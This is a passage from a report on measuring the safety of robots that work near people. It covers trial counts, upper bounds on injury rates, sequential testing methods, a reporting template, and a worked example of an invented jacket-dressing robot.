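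| Policy | Successful runs | Runs with a collision | Upper bound on the collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 of 18 | 0 of 18 | 15% |
| B | 11 of 17 | 2 of 17 | 33% |
| C | 4 of 23 | 0 of 23 | 12% |

Policy C failed most often but has the lowest bound because it had the most runs without a collision. Policy B's two collisions don't show that it is more dangerous than policy A. If two of the 35 runs of A and B had ended in a collision at random, both would have been B's about 23% of the time.

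A safety case needs more than these recommendations provide. In the sample report by Kress-Gazit and colleagues, a robot places an energy bar on a tray, and a run counts as a success even if the robot hits other objects. The two policies had similar success rates, 13 and 14 out of 20, but they failed in different ways. When the first failed, it was mostly because it didn't grasp the bar or dropped it, while the second always picked up the bar but sometimes put it in the wrong place. If the robot were carrying hot tea, those failures would differ greatly in severity.

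### What later work adds and disputes

Abuelsamen agrees with the recommendations but objects that they set no minimum number of trials and no maximum width for the interval. In a later study, a team at the Toyota Research Institute ran 50 real trials and 200 simulated trials for each combination of task, policy and condition. The team warned of a significant risk that many robotics papers are "measuring statistical noise".

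Arkhangelskiy argues against using success within a time limit as the main measure. *PhAIL* records how long each operation takes and treats an operation that fails unrecoverably as never finishing. Unrecoverable failures include losing an object outside the workspace and triggering a safety stop; it puts robots that are merely slow in a separate category. These records are more informative than a success rate, but a safety case would still have to distinguish losing a spoon from stopping close to someone's face.

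Retries and human help can also distort a success rate. Gao and colleagues point out that 90% success with retries is not the same as 90% at the first attempt. They want researchers to report assisted successes separately and to give intervention rates with a stated denominator.

An evaluation can record false successes even when it defines success clearly. Kshirsagar and Rypkema (2026), in *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price*, found that in five of 200 simulated scenes the box started directly above its goal, so the simulator recorded a success after about 0.3 seconds, before the robot had done anything. A policy that never moved would have scored 2.5%, so they excluded those scenes and checked every other success on video.

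Researchers have recently given more attention to dependence between trials. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of simulated factory tasks, a robot does several jobs in a row without a reset, so each job starts from the state the previous one left. The paper therefore recommends treating a whole run as one observation or accounting for the dependence in the analysis. Arkhangelskiy similarly calculates confidence intervals by resampling whole episodes, because operations in the same episode share a starting scene.

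### Sequential testing: stopping early without more false positives

Researchers who check their results repeatedly and stop as soon as they see a difference are more likely to report one that doesn't exist. If two policies are equally good and a team applies an ordinary 5% significance test after each of ten equal batches of trials, it has about a 19% chance of finding a difference at some point. A sequential test keeps this risk at 5% however often the team checks.

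Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, present such a test, called N-SCORE. It keeps a running measure of the evidence that a new policy is better than an old one. The evidence starts at 1, and after each pair of trials the test multiplies it by

1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀).

Here r₁ is the new policy's result and r₀ the old policy's, each between 0 and 1. The factor ξ, also between 0 and 1, works like the size of a bet, and the test sets it before the pair is observed. If ξ is 0.5, the evidence grows by half when only the new policy succeeds and halves when only the old one does. It stays the same when both get the same result.

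If the new policy is no better, the evidence does not grow on average, whatever the bets, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. The team can therefore stop and declare the new policy better as soon as the evidence reaches 20. With ξ fixed at 0.5, eight wins without a loss would be enough.

Snyder and colleagues applied N-SCORE and other sequential tests to existing data from ten robot tasks. The original plan had been 50 trials per policy and task on real robots and 200 in simulation. Stopping early would have saved this share of the trials:

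| How the trials were scored | Real robots | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Success or failure | 16% to 25% | 25% to 35% |
| Partial credit for completed steps | about 45% | about 70% |

Partial credit helps because it can distinguish between two policies that both fail. In a simulated fruit-sorting task, the best test using only success or failure needed 77 trials per policy, while N-SCORE with partial credit needed 18. The savings also depend on how many trials were originally planned, and some comparisons used all of them without reaching a decision.

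*AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to ranking several policies. Ten policies form 45 pairs, and testing each pair separately at the 5% level would produce too many false results. AnyRank limits the chance of an error anywhere in the ranking and uses the results so far to choose which policy to run next. It needed up to 50% fewer real trials than other statistically rigorous methods.

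### Why a policy comparison can't show that harm is rare

Both methods test which policy has the better average result, but a policy can have a better average result than its predecessor and still injure too many people.

Two versions of a robot are also hard to compare when injuries are rare. In almost every pair of hand-overs, neither version of the tea-serving arm injures anyone, so the evidence stays the same. One pair can at most double the evidence, so reaching 20 takes at least five pairs in which only the old version injures someone. If the old version injures a resident in one hand-over in 1,000, the test would need about 5,000 hand-overs with each version, even if the new one never injured anyone.

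A sequential test that gives partial credit for completed steps can favour the more dangerous policy if that policy completes more steps on average but occasionally breaks a wrist.

Developers could use a sequential test to compare one robot's injury rate with a fixed limit, and stop early if the robot turned out to be dangerous. But to show a rate below one in 10,000, they would still need the 30,000 injury-free hand-overs that the rule of three requires. Early stopping therefore saves many trials in policy comparisons, but not in showing that a robot is safe. Gao and colleagues likewise write that safety claims about rare events need exposure counts and dedicated validation. Snyder and colleagues add that their guarantee requires independent trials under unchanged conditions.

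### A reporting template for safety use

The template below adapts published recommendations to robots that work close to people. Items marked "Synthesis" combine several ideas and don't come from any one published checklist.

| Item | What to report | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Version and body | Policy version, robot, gripper, sensors and safety functions, and any change during the test | Gao and colleagues; *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* |
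| Operating conditions | People, places, objects and starting conditions, compared with those expected in service | Kress-Gazit and colleagues for starting conditions; the comparison with service is synthesis |
| Operations and hours | Both totals, and the part of each with a person within reach | Gao and colleagues for exposure; *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* for robot time; the part within reach is synthesis |
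| Refusals | Requests that the robot declined, for each group of users | Synthesis, prompted by the two denominators in the ADOPT trial |
| Interventions | Number and reasons, and what might have happened otherwise | Gao and colleagues for the number; the rest is synthesis |
| Task failures | The definition of success, successes with and without a retry, and causes of failure | Kress-Gazit and colleagues; Gao and colleagues |
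| Hazardous events | The number in each severity class, how many happened in successful operations, and how the testers looked for injuries | Synthesis |
| Upper bounds | One for each severity class, including classes with no events | Gao and colleagues for the calculation; its use for each class is synthesis |
| Dependence | Numbers of people, sites and days, and bounds that allow for repeated trials | Arkhangelskiy; *HolidayFactory 1.0*; the adjusted bounds are synthesis |
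| Stopping rule | The planned length, any early looks at the results, and excluded trials | Gao and colleagues; Snyder and colleagues |

Refusals and interventions have their own rows because both can make a robot look safer than it is. Hazardous events and task failures have separate rows because *Compile Once, Run Cheap* and other studies found dangerous behaviour in successful runs. The PFH of each safety function belongs elsewhere in the safety case.

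### The template filled in for an invented dressing robot

In this invented example, a robot arm helps people put on a jacket. Forty people take part, and the robot dresses each of them 50 times, for a total of 2,000 operations.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version and body | Version 3.2, unchanged throughout; one arm on a fixed base, with a soft gripper and a separate force limit |
| Operating conditions | Seated adults aged 66 to 88 at three day centres; loose jackets; nobody with dementia or a recent fracture; a trained carer beside the stop button |
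| Operations and hours | 2,000 dressings in about 100 hours, always with a person within reach |
| Refusals | 120 of 2,120 requests: 18% for the eight people with stiff shoulders and 2% for everyone else |
| Interventions | 30, of which 12 were to prevent a possible shoulder injury and 18 were to free a snagged sleeve |
| Task failures | 100; of the 1,900 successes, 160 needed a second attempt |
| Hazardous events | 24 near misses, including the 12 that a carer stopped, and six minor injuries; 11 of these 30 events happened in successful dressings; carers checked for injuries after each session and again the next day |
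| Upper bounds | See the next table |
| Dependence | 40 people, three sites, 25 days; four of the six minor injuries happened to one person with a stiff shoulder |
| Stopping rule | 2,000 dressings, planned in advance, with an immediate stop after any serious injury; no exclusions |

The robot succeeded in 95% of the dressings it attempted, in 87% at the first attempt, and in 90% of all requests. There were also six minor injuries, which are not counted in any of these percentages.

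The pattern of minor injuries suggests a correlation of about 0.04 between two dressings of the same person. With 50 dressings each, the formula used earlier for robot fleets makes the 2,000 worth about 2,000/(1 + 49 × 0.04), or 675 independent ones. The last column uses this smaller number for every class:

| Severity | Events | Observed rate | 95% upper bound if all dressings were independent | 95% upper bound allowing for repeats |
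|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near miss: the robot strains the person's arm without injuring it | 24 | 1.2% | 1.7% | 2.2% |
| Minor injury, such as a graze | 6 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Serious injury, such as a dislocated shoulder | 0 | 0 | 0.15% | 0.44% |
| Death | 0 | 0 | 0.15% | 0.44% |

The strongest claim that the data support is that, with 95% confidence, version 3.2 on this arm seriously injures or kills someone in fewer than one dressing in 225. The claim covers only dressings in which the robot puts a loose jacket on a seated older adult like the participants while a trained carer is ready to stop it. It also assumes that serious injuries cluster no more strongly than the minor ones did.

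The data do not support the claim that the robot seriously injures someone in fewer than one dressing in 10,000 and can work without a carer. Showing that the injury rate is that low would take about 89,000 dressings without a serious injury, and so nearly 1,800 participants, if each person were still dressed 50 times and the correlation were the same.

The second part fails because of the interventions. If all 12 stopped movements would have caused a serious injury, the rate without a carer would be 0.6%. The upper bound would then be about 1%, even if all the dressings were independent. The developers could use recorded forces to estimate how many of the 12 would have ended in injury, but the trial can't show that the number is zero.

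### Objections to the template

**Burden on small laboratories.** Abuelsamen proposes a detailed protocol of this kind for robot hands. Comparing two policies on three tasks would take 942 real trials, or about 16 hours at one minute each, not counting repairs and scoring. Simulation can be much cheaper. Kshirsagar and Rypkema ran 200 simulated trials in 38 minutes for about $3.50, although for only one task. Automated resets can also reduce the work of testing real robots, but they don't help much when a test needs 40 older people and a carer.

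Most of the template takes little effort to complete, however. A laboratory that runs only 20 trials can still record the version, refusals, interventions and hazardous events. If no injuries occurred, it would report an upper bound of 14% on the injury rate. This is too high for a robot to work near people, but it is a legitimate result for early research. Small laboratories could also combine their counts if they used the same robot, policy version and definitions.

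**Incentives to hide bad results.** A company that reports six minor injuries may look worse than a competitor that reports only a 95% success rate. Researchers face similar pressure, and Abuelsamen doubts that reviewers will favor a paper with 57 matched trials on one task over one with 20 unmatched trials on each of five tasks. A template can't prevent a developer from leaving out an injury, but it makes some omissions easier to spot, because readers can see when the row for interventions is missing.

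Buyers and regulators have more influence, since they can refuse a robot whose developer doesn't provide the figures. They could ask for a public test plan, an independent scorer and a record of every trial. Publishing the plan in advance makes it harder for the developer to change the definition of an injury or quietly extend the test after a bad result.

Assessors may disagree about how severe an injury is. For example, a bruise that is minor for most people may be serious for someone who takes blood thinners. If another assessor counted two of the six minor injuries as serious, the upper bound for serious injuries would rise from 0.15% to 0.31%, assuming independent dressings. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* does not assume that one acceptable level of risk applies to all robots and uses, and a single severity scale is unlikely to suit them all either. Developers should therefore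 describe each event, including the force, the part of the body and any treatment, so that readers can classify it themselves.

The bound of 0.44% looks more precise than it is, because it depends on a correlation estimated from only six minor injuries. If the dressings were independent, the bound would be 0.15%. If whether the robot caused a serious injury depended only on the person, the test would amount to 40 trials and the bound would be 7.2%. The report should give this range, the value the developers consider most plausible, and their reasons. Leaving out the bounds would be worse, because many readers would take "no serious injuries in 2,000 dressings" as evidence that the robot is much safer than the data can show.
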